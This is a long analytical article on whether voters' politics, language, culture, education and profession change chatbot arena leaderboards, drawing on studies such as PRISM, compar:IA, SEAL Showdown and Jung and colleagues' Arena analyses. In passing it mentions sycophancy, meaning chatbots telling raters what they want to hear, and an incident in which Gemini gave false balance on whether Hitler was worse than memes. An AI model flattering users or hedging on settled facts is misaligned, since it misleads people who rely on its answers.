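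A Democrat could notice that an answer leans left and like it for that reason, so the researchers also asked about quality. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*, which covers models released by late summer 2025, compares the quality ratings of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other groups did, but all three groups gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant. Hall later told the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by Jewish World Review as *AI politically biased*, that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party.

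If that holds in an arena, the voters' political mix would affect the size of a balanced model's lead more than its rank. The two parties are more likely to prefer different models when one model leans left and the other leans right, because each party might choose its own side's answer. Such pairs seem to have been uncommon in this study, as respondents thought nearly all the models leaned the same way. If a company released a popular model with a clear conservative slant, the voters' politics could matter more.

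### Is it neutrality that people like?

People who dislike an answer for some other reason may also call it slanted, so a link between perceived slant and low quality ratings doesn't prove that the slant lowered the ratings. A second part of the study provides better evidence. The researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, and respondents found these answers less slanted and of higher quality, and said they would be more likely to use the model. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

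However, as well as changing the slant, the instruction made the answers cover more arguments and use words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often. Hall said that people like it when a model "puts in the effort to describe all of the different arguments", so respondents may partly have been rewarding thoroughness. Style control wouldn't remove that effect from an arena ranking unless the thorough answers were also longer or formatted differently.

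A preference for balance can also lead raters to misjudge answers. The researchers mostly chose questions about conflicting values, which have no agreed correct answer. On a question with a settled answer, a model that gives equal space to both sides may seem fair and still be wrong. Hall mentions an extreme case from February 2024, when Google's Gemini declined to say whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Google quickly fixed this, but raters could easily overlook subtler cases. Hall accepts that people may see a factually correct answer as biased, and plans to test questions with clear facts.

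The Polarization Research Lab has released the data, so other researchers may be able to rank the models by quality separately for each party. Those rankings would be closer to an arena's leaderboard than the published averages are. The models are now more than a year old, so the rankings would be more useful for comparing the parties than for choosing a chatbot.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

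Some research suggests that people favour answers that support the opinions they have expressed, which seems to conflict with Hall's results. Li and colleagues reported this preference in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), an analysis of votes on real chatbot conversations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists agreement with the user among the known influences on ratings, citing work by Sharma and colleagues. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear sycophancy.

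The two sets of findings may both be right, because their participants had different tasks. Hall's respondents judged answers to neutrally worded questions that someone else had written. An arena visitor might type, "Explain why rent control always backfires." That person has asked for an argument, so they could reasonably vote against a balanced essay. Raters may therefore prefer agreement more strongly in an arena than in Hall's study. Testing this would require the same people to judge answers both to neutral questions and to ones that state their own opinion.

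People may also underestimate how much their values influence them. Chen and colleagues analysed 1,396 participants in the PRISM study, who first rated how important seven qualities were in an AI model and later explained why they chose particular responses. Before chatting, participants rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at 54 out of 100 on average, the lowest of the seven. When they explained their choices, the average was 67. No other quality's average rose.

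Part of that rise may come from how the researchers collected the answers. When explaining a choice, participants could mark a quality as not applicable, and they did so for values in 21% of the conversations on topics they chose themselves. Leaving out the conversations where values seemed irrelevant would raise the average. PRISM also asked people to discuss their values or a controversial subject in about 60% of the conversations that Chen and colleagues used, a far higher share than in an arena.

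Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved predictions of a person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy, while a better model of what everyone likes added 1.11 points. They didn't examine politics separately, and a typical participant had only six conversations, so the analysis may have missed some stable preferences.

Raters can reward a chatbot for agreeing with them only if they notice that it agrees. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that either shared their view on an issue or opposed it, and then said whether it had mostly agreed with them. Most answered correctly, but some people who had talked to an opposing chatbot didn't think it had disagreed. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone may have hidden the disagreement. Most commercial chatbots are also polite, so fewer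 votes may depend on whether an answer takes the rater's side.

### Political disputes on Arena

Jung and colleagues searched 2,895 Arena battles about history and geopolitics for political disputes. Three AI models labelled each prompt and answer by majority vote. The models classed 1,158 prompts as being about political or historical disputes on which people could reasonably differ. Of the 2,316 answers to these prompts, 139 (6%) took a side, 22 (1%) were refusals, and the rest presented several viewpoints.

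How often models took a side depended on the question. They did so 21.5% of the time when prompts asked for a value judgement, such as whether Israel or Palestine is right. They took a side 16.4% of the time on Chinese political and historical issues, including Tiananmen Square and the status of Taiwan, and 6.5% of the time on other requests to evaluate political or historical events.

In 81 battles, visitors picked a winner between an answer that took a side and a balanced one. They chose the one that took a side 54% of the time. Jung and colleagues had expected balanced answers to do better, but they found no significant preference either way (p = 0.25). In 81 tosses, a fair coin would come up heads at least that often about a quarter of the time.

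The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 65%, so Arena's visitors may slightly prefer balanced answers or clearly prefer ones that take a side. If the true figure is 54%, researchers would need about 1,200 such battles for a good chance of detecting the preference. At the rate these battles occur in this sample, getting that many would take around 2 million votes. Arena has collected far more votes than that but has released only a small fraction of them.

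A larger sample would still not reveal the voters' politics, because Jung and colleagues recorded whether an answer took a side but not which side, and the vote data contain nothing about the voters' own positions. If answers that took a side won exactly half of their battles, every voter might be indifferent to balance, or half might have rewarded a side they agreed with while the other half rejected one they opposed. American party labels would also be of little use for a voter in Jakarta who asks about Taiwan.

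It isn't always clear what counts as taking a side. When three people labelled a selection of the answers, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The three AI models agreed slightly more, at 0.66. An answer can present both sides and still lean towards one through what it emphasises or leaves out. This may explain why Hall's respondents saw a slant in most models while Jung and colleagues classed more than nine in ten answers as balanced.

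Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked 16 places lower on these disputes than it did overall, the largest drop of any model. It also took a side most often, in roughly 30% of its battles on these prompts. The two models with the next highest rates, a version of DeepSeek R1 and a version of Qwen3, are also Chinese.

Taking a side didn't generally lose models votes in this sample, but visitors may have objected to the particular side Kimi K2 took, or to missing or inaccurate information. Kimi's drop could also be due to chance. With 53 models and 1,158 battles, the average model had about 44 battles, of which perhaps 32 had a winner. A win rate based on 32 battles has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and the model with the largest drop out of 53 probably had some bad luck.

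Jung and colleagues warn that arenas may favour models whose answers match the views of the largest groups of voters. This is a reasonable concern, but their data can't show whether it has happened.

### When both answers take the same side

Raters' politics could affect their votes even when they agree equally with both answers. Conservatives and liberals might, for example, differ in how much they value evidence or a sympathetic tone. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) provide a rare test of this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They collected 192 debates about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 students and nine AI systems (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three configurations).

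Robinson and colleagues recruited 3,234 people in Britain through Prolific. Each person read three pairs of debate excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker in each pair. The two speakers in a pair always argued for the same political side, so raters couldn't simply vote for the one they agreed with. Robinson and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all 9,702 judgements and then separately to those of each political group.

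| Raters' leaning | Raters | Share of judgements | Pairs of debaters in a different order from the overall ranking (of 231) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1,591 | 49% | 7 |
| Centre | 1,194 | 37% | 8 |
| Right | 447 | 14% | 25 |

Even the right-leaning group agreed with the overall ranking on 89% of pairs. Its larger difference doesn't necessarily reflect politics. Left-leaning raters made nearly half of the judgements in the overall ranking, so that ranking was bound to resemble theirs. Smaller groups also produce noisier rankings. The 475 raters aged 51 to 60, a group about the same size as the right-leaning one, disagreed with the overall ranking on 19 pairs. That is only about six fewer than the right-leaning group, so group size might explain most of the right-leaning group's disagreements.

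Right-leaning raters' ranking was also closer to a second ranking, in which a speaker won a debate under formal rules of argument if the opponent conceded or withdrew. Robinson and colleagues suggest that these raters may give more weight to logic and less to style. But they did no significance tests, and they describe the differences between groups as hypotheses to check with larger and more balanced samples. The formal ranking is also uncertain, because each AI system judged whether it had conceded.

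Groups of raters would probably agree less on a leaderboard than they did in this study. Here, raters ranked all nine AI systems above all 13 students. Any groups that shared that preference would put 117 of the 231 pairs in the same order, even if they disagreed about which systems were best. The leading models in an arena are much closer to one another than these systems were to the students.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, also had people with different politics rate a shared set of answers. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five answers to questions related to gender. Conservatives rated the answers about 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The two groups' ratings didn't differ significantly on toxicity,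 stereotyping or helpfulness. Of the five qualities, helpfulness is probably the closest to what an arena vote measures.

Ratings of single answers can differ between groups without affecting a ranking. If conservatives give every answer a slightly higher mark for sensitivity, they will still put the answers in the same order as liberals. Ali and colleagues used answers from only one model, so their study can't show whether conservatives and liberals would prefer different models.

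### How far could politics move the overall ranking?

Hall cites a survey estimate that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. Political questions make up a much smaller share of prompts, because a person who asks one may ask dozens of other questions. The 1,158 disputes were 0.85% of the votes in Jung and colleagues' data. The true share is probably higher, because they didn't search categories such as public policy, religion and ethics.

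If one party's raters cast too large a share of the votes, the error in a model's win rate is their excess share times the gap between the win rates the two parties' raters give the model. If the parties disagree only in some battles, the error in the overall win rate is the error in those battles times their share of all battles.

Suppose Democrats cast 80% of the votes on a site meant to represent a population split evenly between the two parties. Suppose also that a model wins 65% of Democrats' votes on political prompts and 35% of Republicans' votes. The model would then win 59% of the political battles instead of 50%. The table shows how the overall ranking would change under three assumptions about where the parties disagree. All the figures except the 0.85% are illustrative.

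| Where the parties disagree | Share of battles | Gap between parties | Error in overall win rate | Error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disputes that Jung and colleagues found | 0.85% | 30 points | 0.08 points | 0.5 |
| A broader set of political prompts | 5% | 30 points | 0.45 points | 3 |
| All prompts | 100% | 2 points | 0.6 points | 4 |

The first error would be too small to notice, because the confidence interval for a leading model on Arena can extend 9 points either side of its score. The second could move a model a few places in the most crowded part of the leaderboard. The distortion would be much larger, about 63 points, in a ranking based only on political prompts, which would matter to a school choosing a chatbot for civics lessons.

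In the last row, a slight partisan difference that applies to every prompt has more effect than a large one that applies only to political prompts. There is some reason to think such slight differences exist, because the average shift for political groups in HUMAINE was 1.5 places even though probably few of the conversations were political. Chance may explain some of that shift, and so may other differences between the parties' supporters, such as age, religion or where they live. Prolific could test this by removing the political conversations from HUMAINE's data, comparing people of similar age from each party, and checking how much of the difference remains.

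## Do culture and language change which model wins?

In Arena's votes, people who write in English sometimes prefer one of two models, while people who write in Polish, Russian or Chinese prefer the other. The evidence for any single pair of models is weak, and the reason may not be culture, since one model may write better Polish. When researchers showed the same answers to people in five countries, people within each country disagreed widely about them.

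### Pairs of models that divide the languages

Khalaf and colleagues searched Arena votes from April to July 2025 for preference reversals between languages. They kept 23 of the 53 models and the four most common languages, which left 26,172 votes on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. For each pair of models, they checked which one won more votes in each language. A pair's reversal rate is the chance that two randomly drawn language groups prefer different models, where groups with more votes on the pair are more likely to be drawn.

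For example, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 among Chinese, Polish and Russian voters, who cast 32 votes on the pair, but lost among English voters, who cast 54. The groups that preferred Gemini cast 37% of the votes. The published rate for the pair is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or 47%, which is the chance that two draws land on groups that prefer different models. A rate calculated this way can't exceed 50%, because both draws can land on groups that prefer the same model.

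These are the five pairs with the highest rates. The numbers in brackets are votes on the pair in each language.

| Winner among English voters | Winner among most other voters | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (54) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Chinese 5, Polish 17, Russian 10) | 47% |
| Gemma 3 (64) | Llama 4 Maverick (Chinese 8, Polish 13, Russian 13) | 45% |
| Mistral Medium (127) | Llama 4 Maverick (Chinese 19, Polish 30, Russian 14) | 44% |
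| o4 Mini (115) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Chinese 10, Polish 28, Russian 11) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (64, and Russian 8) | Qwen3 30B (Chinese 10, Polish 20) | 42% |

Khalaf and colleagues highlight the first pair, because Opus is the stronger model overall. (They call it Opus 4 Thinking in their discussion but list it as plain Opus 4 in their results.)

The rate reflects which model each group prefers, but not by how much. A language that splits 51 to 49 affects the rate as much as one that splits 80 to 20, so a rate of 47% doesn't mean that 47% of voters disagreed with the rest. The rate also doesn't account for the small number of votes. A majority of the five Chinese votes could be three against two, and even the 54 English votes have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

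Khalaf and colleagues also picked these five pairs as the most extreme of 253. If two models are evenly matched in every language, the Chinese, Polish and Russian voters will all side against the English ones about one time in eight. If 50 of the 253 pairs were that close, chance alone would produce about six pairs with this split, and the table has four. Seventeen votes are too few to choose a chatbot for Polish speakers. Still, some of the differences between languages are probably real, because a mix of models chosen to suit every language also did better with the least satisfied group in votes the researchers had set aside for testing.

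### Is it the model's skill or the rater's taste?

A Polish speaker who votes against Opus may dislike its manner or may have noticed clumsy Polish. Most Polish speakers will probably agree about clumsy Polish, and the developer can fix it, but improving the grammar won't help if Polish speakers have different tastes from other voters. Arena's votes can't separate these explanations, or rule out that speakers of different languages ask for different things.

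The models' skill clearly mattered in 2024. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 models in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions for each language, half about health and finance and half about local culture. One Kannada question asked why film stars become prominent in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. The judges worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in every Indian state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities. As in an arena, they compared anonymous answers. They did this on their phones and gave a spoken reason for each choice. Three people judged each of the 21,690 battles, and the majority decided.

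OpenAI's GPT-4o did best in most of the languages, followed by Meta's Llama 3 70B. Models adapted for Indian languages mostly ranked in the middle. Many of these were versions of small open models such as Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Without the extra training, those small models ranked at the bottom in every language. The training seems to have helped a great deal, but not enough for the adapted models to beat larger general-purpose ones, even though half of the questions were about local culture.

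The models are now well out of date, and 20 questions per language is a small number for ranking a dozen or more models. The three judges who compared each pair of answers shared a language but still disagreed quite often, with an agreement score of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. Because only speakers of a language judged the answers in it, the study can't show whether Tamil and Punjabi speakers have different tastes.

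### English speakers around the world

Researchers can remove differences in language skill by having everyone use the same language. Kirk and colleagues did this in PRISM by recruiting only English speakers, who were born in 75 countries. As far as they knew, PRISM was the first dataset to link ratings of chatbots' answers to detailed surveys of the raters, covering their country of birth and residence, religion, ethnicity and education.

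Kirk and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific in late 2023. The British and American samples each had at least 300 people and roughly matched the census. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop countries with many Prolific workers from dominating. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words to reduce the influence of length.

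To rank the models, they turned the ratings into wins and losses and used a method related to PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It simulates a walk from model to model, where each step tends to go to a model that beat the current one. The models where the walk spends the most time rank highest.

The ranking changed with the participants' region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven places higher in Africa. Everyone wrote in English, so the models' weakness in languages such as Hindi or Swahili can't explain these shifts. Differences in topic could, since Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region.

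Chance could also explain much of these shifts. No more than 900 people came from countries other than Britain and the United States, and Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people could hardly separate the ten best models. The seven-place shifts are also among the largest across 21 models and several regions, so luck probably exaggerated them.

The same ranking method gave clearly different results for PRISM and Chatbot Arena data. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and small open models such as Zephyr 7B did significantly better. PRISM's participants were more international, but other differences between the two could also explain the results. PRISM paid people, limited the length of answers, and asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects. Participants gave lower ratings to refusals and to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal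 opinions", so a cautious model would have ranked lower in PRISM even if all the participants had come from one country.

Later analyses of PRISM by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale and by Chen and colleagues found that background only weakly predicted preferences, and people from the same country often disagreed. In the American sample, when the most popular model was among the four answers, people preferred it only 45% of the time, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance.

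### Disagreement within countries

Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey, part of the Community Alignment study, measured differences in taste more directly because participants judged the same set of prepared answers. Professionals translated the prompts and answers into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so a model couldn't lose votes for writing poor Italian, though a translation can still read better in one language than in another.

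For 70% of the prompts, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasise personal autonomy.

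Participants scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced answer, and 0 for a traditional or survival answer. Their average on each dimension measured their preference. In all five countries, scores clustered around the middle, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. A Brazilian and an American could easily be closer in their preferences to each other than to their neighbours, so a ranking for Brazil would still average over people who want quite different answers.

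The scores probably overstate how much people differ, because each person's score rests on few answers. Of the 20 prompts each participant saw, about 14 would have concerned these dimensions, or seven per dimension if they were split evenly. The main analysis also dropped the cases where someone chose the fourth option, Llama's default answer. Someone with no leaning who picked at random among the other three answers would still score at least 0.2 away from the middle about a quarter of the time. The models' scores are steadier because each averages all the relevant prompts.

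Random choices can't explain why the models' English answers were nearly all secular and in favour of self-expression, however. To score them, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each reply with the balanced answer. (GPT-4o had identified the values in the prepared answers correctly 80% to 91% of the time.)

Zhang and colleagues found that the models covered only 41% of people's preferences. They took the lowest score any model received on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one dimension, which means they leaned further towards traditional or survival values. The exact percentage depends on noisy individual scores, but the gap between people and models is large.

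The models' leaning was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. A model that wins on Arena in English but loses in Hindi may have expressed different values in the two languages, so English and Hindi speakers could vote differently even if they had identical tastes.

### Preferences for answers that no model gives

An arena can only measure preferences between the answers it shows. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling after a death in the family. Forty percent of the site's visitors would prefer an answer that draws on religious faith, and 60% would prefer a secular one. Models A and B both give secular answers, but A writes slightly better, so 55% of each group votes for A, and a researcher comparing the two groups' votes would find no difference.

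If model C, which offers religious consolation, is added and everyone votes for the kind of answer they want, C wins 40% of its battles against A and against B. It ranks last, although it is the first choice of 40% of visitors. In a country where 60% want a religious answer, C would rank first. The votes between A and B did not show this difference in taste between the two populations.

Ordinary sampling rarely produces a model like C. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers to their prompts from a single model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival one. An arena shows two answers, so if every answer had the same independent chance of expressing traditional values, only about 8% of battles would pair a traditional answer with a non-traditional one. For survival values, the figure would be about 16%. The true shares on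 Arena are probably lower, because the researchers chose prompts where values could matter, and many visitors want help with code.

Raising a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, did not reliably produce a wider range of values. Asking for diverse values directly worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model for "four responses that represent diverse values", 60% of the sets included an answer expressing traditional values and 53% included one expressing survival values, though the models seldom expressed either by default.

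PRISM has the same gap, even though its answers came from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's answers to test four common methods of steering a model towards each of the four values. All four worked poorly, but they worked much better with answers that a single model had written to differ from one another. The variety of the answers mattered more than the number of models for revealing what people want.

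Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. An arena can't easily copy the method, because it is supposed to rank the answers that models normally give. It could add models built to express other values, but only if such models exist and can compete on everything else.

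### Does a French arena favour a French model?

France's compar:IA is a useful comparison with Arena because it works in much the same way but has a mostly French-speaking audience. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that 89% of the site's prompts are in French and fewer than 9% are in English. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

Models from the French company Mistral have done very well there. One version of the ranking, described by the French AI school aivancity, put Mistral Medium 3.1 first, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. In the ranking of 16 June 2026, published in compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard*, Mistral's models were second and third, Anthropic's best was sixth and OpenAI's best was 18th. The margins of error are wide enough that the Mistral model in second place could actually be about ninth, and OpenAI's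 best about fourth.

Patriotism is an unlikely reason, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. Mistral's models might write better French, or their answers might suit French tastes. But *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that the result depends heavily on style control, which corrects for length and formatting. The table shows where five models ranked on compar:IA's live leaderboard on 27 July 2026.

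| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |

Mistral Medium lost much of its lead after the correction, so its high place seems to owe more to longer answers or heavier formatting than to better French. French users might like such answers more than other people do, which would be a kind of cultural difference. Zilinskas and colleagues can't test this against Arena's published estimates, because they measured formatting on a different scale from Arena's.

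They compared whole rankings by matching compar:IA's models with the same models on Arena's leaderboards of 16 July 2026 and calculating rank correlations. They used Arena's French ranking as well as its overall one, which can show whether language explains the differences between the two sites.

| Rankings compared | Arena's overall ranking (49 models) | Arena's French ranking (40 models) |
|---|---|---|
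| Neither site's ranking adjusted for style | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Both adjusted for style | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A correlation of 0.79 among 49 models means a model's rank on one site typically differs from its rank on the other by about nine places. The two sites broadly rank the same models highly, but would often put closely ranked models in a different order.

The compar:IA ranking is no closer to Arena's French ranking than to Arena's overall one. If the French language were the main reason for the differences, we would expect it to be closer to the French one. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that French speakers everywhere share a distinct favourite. It isn't conclusive, because Arena's French ranking uses far fewer votes than the overall one, so chance affects it more, and the two columns cover different numbers of models.

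Culture is only one possible cause of the remaining differences. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and a national programme for teaching digital skills was expected to bring more than 1.5 million students to the site in 2026. Science and education are the site's most common topics. Its votes may therefore reflect what students like, or what suits homework, as much as what French people in general like. Termignon and colleagues can't check this because the site doesn't collect users' age, profession or education. They also suspect that the site's publicity encourages people to ask more questions about French language and culture than they normally would.

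The models may not be exactly the same on both sites either. Some of the companies that run models for compar:IA may use compressed versions without saying so, and for a time the site ran open models without the standing instructions that companies usually give their own models. These technical differences could lower a model several places in the ranking without users noticing them.

compar:IA's expansion abroad may allow a better test. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open digital projects, lists Danish, Swedish and Lithuanian versions of the site's interface and says deployment has begun in Denmark. If the same site runs in several countries, researchers could compare national rankings without also comparing two companies' methods. To separate taste from language skill, they would still need to show people in each country translations of the same answers and record who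 voted.

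## Do education, profession and experience with chatbots change the verdict?

Software engineers rank coding models somewhat differently from other people. Arena's voters became harder to please between 2023 and 2024, but they favoured the stronger models about as often as before. No arena study seems to have isolated the effect of formal education. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether raters notice wrong answers, but noticing them depends on effort and subject knowledge as well as schooling.

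### How often do voters pick the correct answer?

Mathematics is a good test case because many questions have one right answer. Jung and colleagues started with 8,035 Arena prompts in the maths category and used an AI model to pick out the 2,773 that had a definite answer. Two AI models then marked the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles in which the models agreed.

Exactly one answer was correct in 23% of these battles, and voters chose it 74% of the time. They went wrong on complex formulas and on precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The remaining 26% may include ties as well as votes for the wrong answer. With about 490 such battles, the 74% has a margin of error of about 4 points, not counting any mistakes that the two AI markers shared.

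In another 67% of the battles, both answers were correct, and voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. This is reasonable, because one correct answer can be easier to follow than another. Voters picked a winner more often across all the votes in the data, 72.5% of the time, so they seem to have noticed that two correct answers differed less. They didn't agree on what makes a good explanation. When both answers were correct, an AI model classed 50% of the winners as concise and 48% as elaborate.

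Mistaken votes don't necessarily change the order of the models. Suppose Ash gets 90% of sums right and Birch gets 80%, independently of each other. Ash alone is right in 18% of battles and Birch alone in 8%. If voters always chose the correct answer in those battles and split evenly in the rest, Ash would win 55% of all battles and lead by 35 rating points. If they chose the wrong answer in 26% of the battles where only one model was right, Ash would still come first with 52.4% of all battles, but its lead would halve to 17 points. The order changes only if mistakes benefit some models more than others, for example because their wrong answers look more convincing.

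### What happens when experts check the answers?

LMSYS tested the quality of its visitors' votes early on, for its 2024 paper on the arena. It took 160 random battles between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, and another 160 between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, whom LMSYS called experts, judged the same answers without seeing the models' names. They checked facts with a search engine and typically spent three to five minutes on each battle.

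| | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Visitors agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, experts 1 and 2 | 89.4% and 86.9% | 82.5% and 89.4% |

LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality, and attributed most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But the matches were so one-sided that, ignoring ties, a visitor and an expert voting independently at these win rates would agree between 67% and 75% of the time anyway. The experts also gave GPT-4 Turbo a bigger lead than the visitors did, as we would expect if visitors' mistakes shrink the gaps between models.

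In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared how crowd workers and experts rated answers with known faults. They chose 40 general questions and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each, some with factual errors, some with bad English and some cut to about half the length. They then corrected GPT-4's output by hand. One answer with major errors, on how to deal with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day. The crowd workers were 377 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

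| Version of the answer | Crowd's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

By these scores, the crowd would prefer the long answer with major errors to the short correct one 58% of the time, while the experts would prefer the short correct one 69% of the time. The experts made only 200 comparisons, about 33 for each version, so their scores are rough.

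The two groups differed in ways other than education. Wu and Aji paid the experts more, and the experts spent about two minutes on each comparison. Some of the crowd may have had master's degrees too. In the LMSYS study, the students were told to check facts, while Arena's visitors got no instructions. To isolate the effect of education, researchers would have to give people with and without degrees the same answers, pay and instructions, and match them on knowledge of the subject. SEAL Showdown records its users' education, so it could at least compare graduates and non-graduates in the same profession.

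More recent work suggests that expertise may not be the main reason for such disagreements. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. The two experts disagreed with each other half of the time, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowd workers and the experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs.

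Jha made the same comparison with MT-Bench, an older set of test questions. One group had created the test, and the other consisted of hired experts, who were mostly graduate students according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Both groups were highly educated, yet they chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items, almost as often as the crowd and the experts did in MultiPref. The two datasets contain different tasks, but two groups evidently don't need to differ in education to disagree on about 9% of items.

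The six models in each dataset ranked in the same order whichever group judged them. Jha warns against finding this very reassuring, because six models are usually far enough apart to stay in order. Switching from crowd workers to experts changed a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points. Jha estimates that a shift of that size would change at least one model's rank 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six models, 86% of the time with ten models, and almost always with 20.

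That condition is easy to meet, since two adjacent models swapping ranks would count. The calculation also assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that their shifts are independent, and some of the 2-point shift must be due to chance. Still, Arena ranks far more than 20 models, so replacing its voters with experts would almost certainly reorder some of them.

The gap between lay people and experts may be larger when the quality of an answer is hard to describe. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies to people who had shared a personal difficulty. In 48% of the conversations in which experts considered a reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

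Averaging ratings helps, however. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, lay raters hardly agreed with one another about how soothing a reply was (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two experts agreed at 0.80. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating at 0.53. An arena also pools many votes, so its results will usually be closer to expert opinion than a typical visitor's votes are, but pooling can't remove a mistake that most visitors make.

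### Do professions prefer different models?

SEAL Showdown gets its users' jobs from their résumés, which makes it possible to test whether profession matters. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed 108,176 battles from May 2024 to November 2025, with users in 12 professional groups. The researchers work for Scale, which sells evaluation services and data from specialists, so the company benefits commercially if professionals want different models from everyone else.

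They compared a ranking formula that ignores profession with one that includes it. The second had 209 extra terms, which would be the right number for 12 professions and 20 models if each profession had its own adjustment for each model. The statistic that measures how much these terms improved the fit was 393. Extra terms always improve the fit a little, but if profession made no difference, the statistic should be around 209 and would exceed 243 only about 5% of the time.

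Part of this was due to topic, since lawyers ask more about law and programmers more about code. When Gu and colleagues also accounted for the prompt's topic, the statistic fell to 305. Topic therefore explains about half of the improvement beyond what chance would produce. The rest is still too large to be luck, but the result is probably less certain than the test implies because some users voted more than once.

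The effect is also small. With more than 100,000 battles, the test can detect differences that hardly matter to an individual. If the test used all the battles, knowing the voter's profession improved its predictions by roughly 0.1% on the test's scale. As with age, a profession's average ranking can still differ noticeably from everyone else's.

The article describes only one profession's preferences in any detail. Gu and colleagues compared software engineers with everyone else in 32,535 battles about coding. Engineers gave higher scores than everyone else did to all four models in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family: Sonnet and Haiku, each with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before answering. The difference therefore persists within one type of task.

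It may still come from the prompts, because engineers don't ask the same coding questions as other people. Software and IT professionals wrote 30% of all technology prompts on the site, but 50% of those about setting up and securing large computer systems and only 19% of those about creating and running AI models.

The contrast is greater in medicine and law. Medical professionals wrote 11% of all health prompts, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3% of those about exercise or tiredness. Gu and colleagues classed 61% of medical professionals' questions about medicine as highly difficult, and 51% of legal professionals' questions about law. A ranking based on everyone's medical questions will therefore reflect many questions doctors would rarely ask.

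### Hard questions and expert voters

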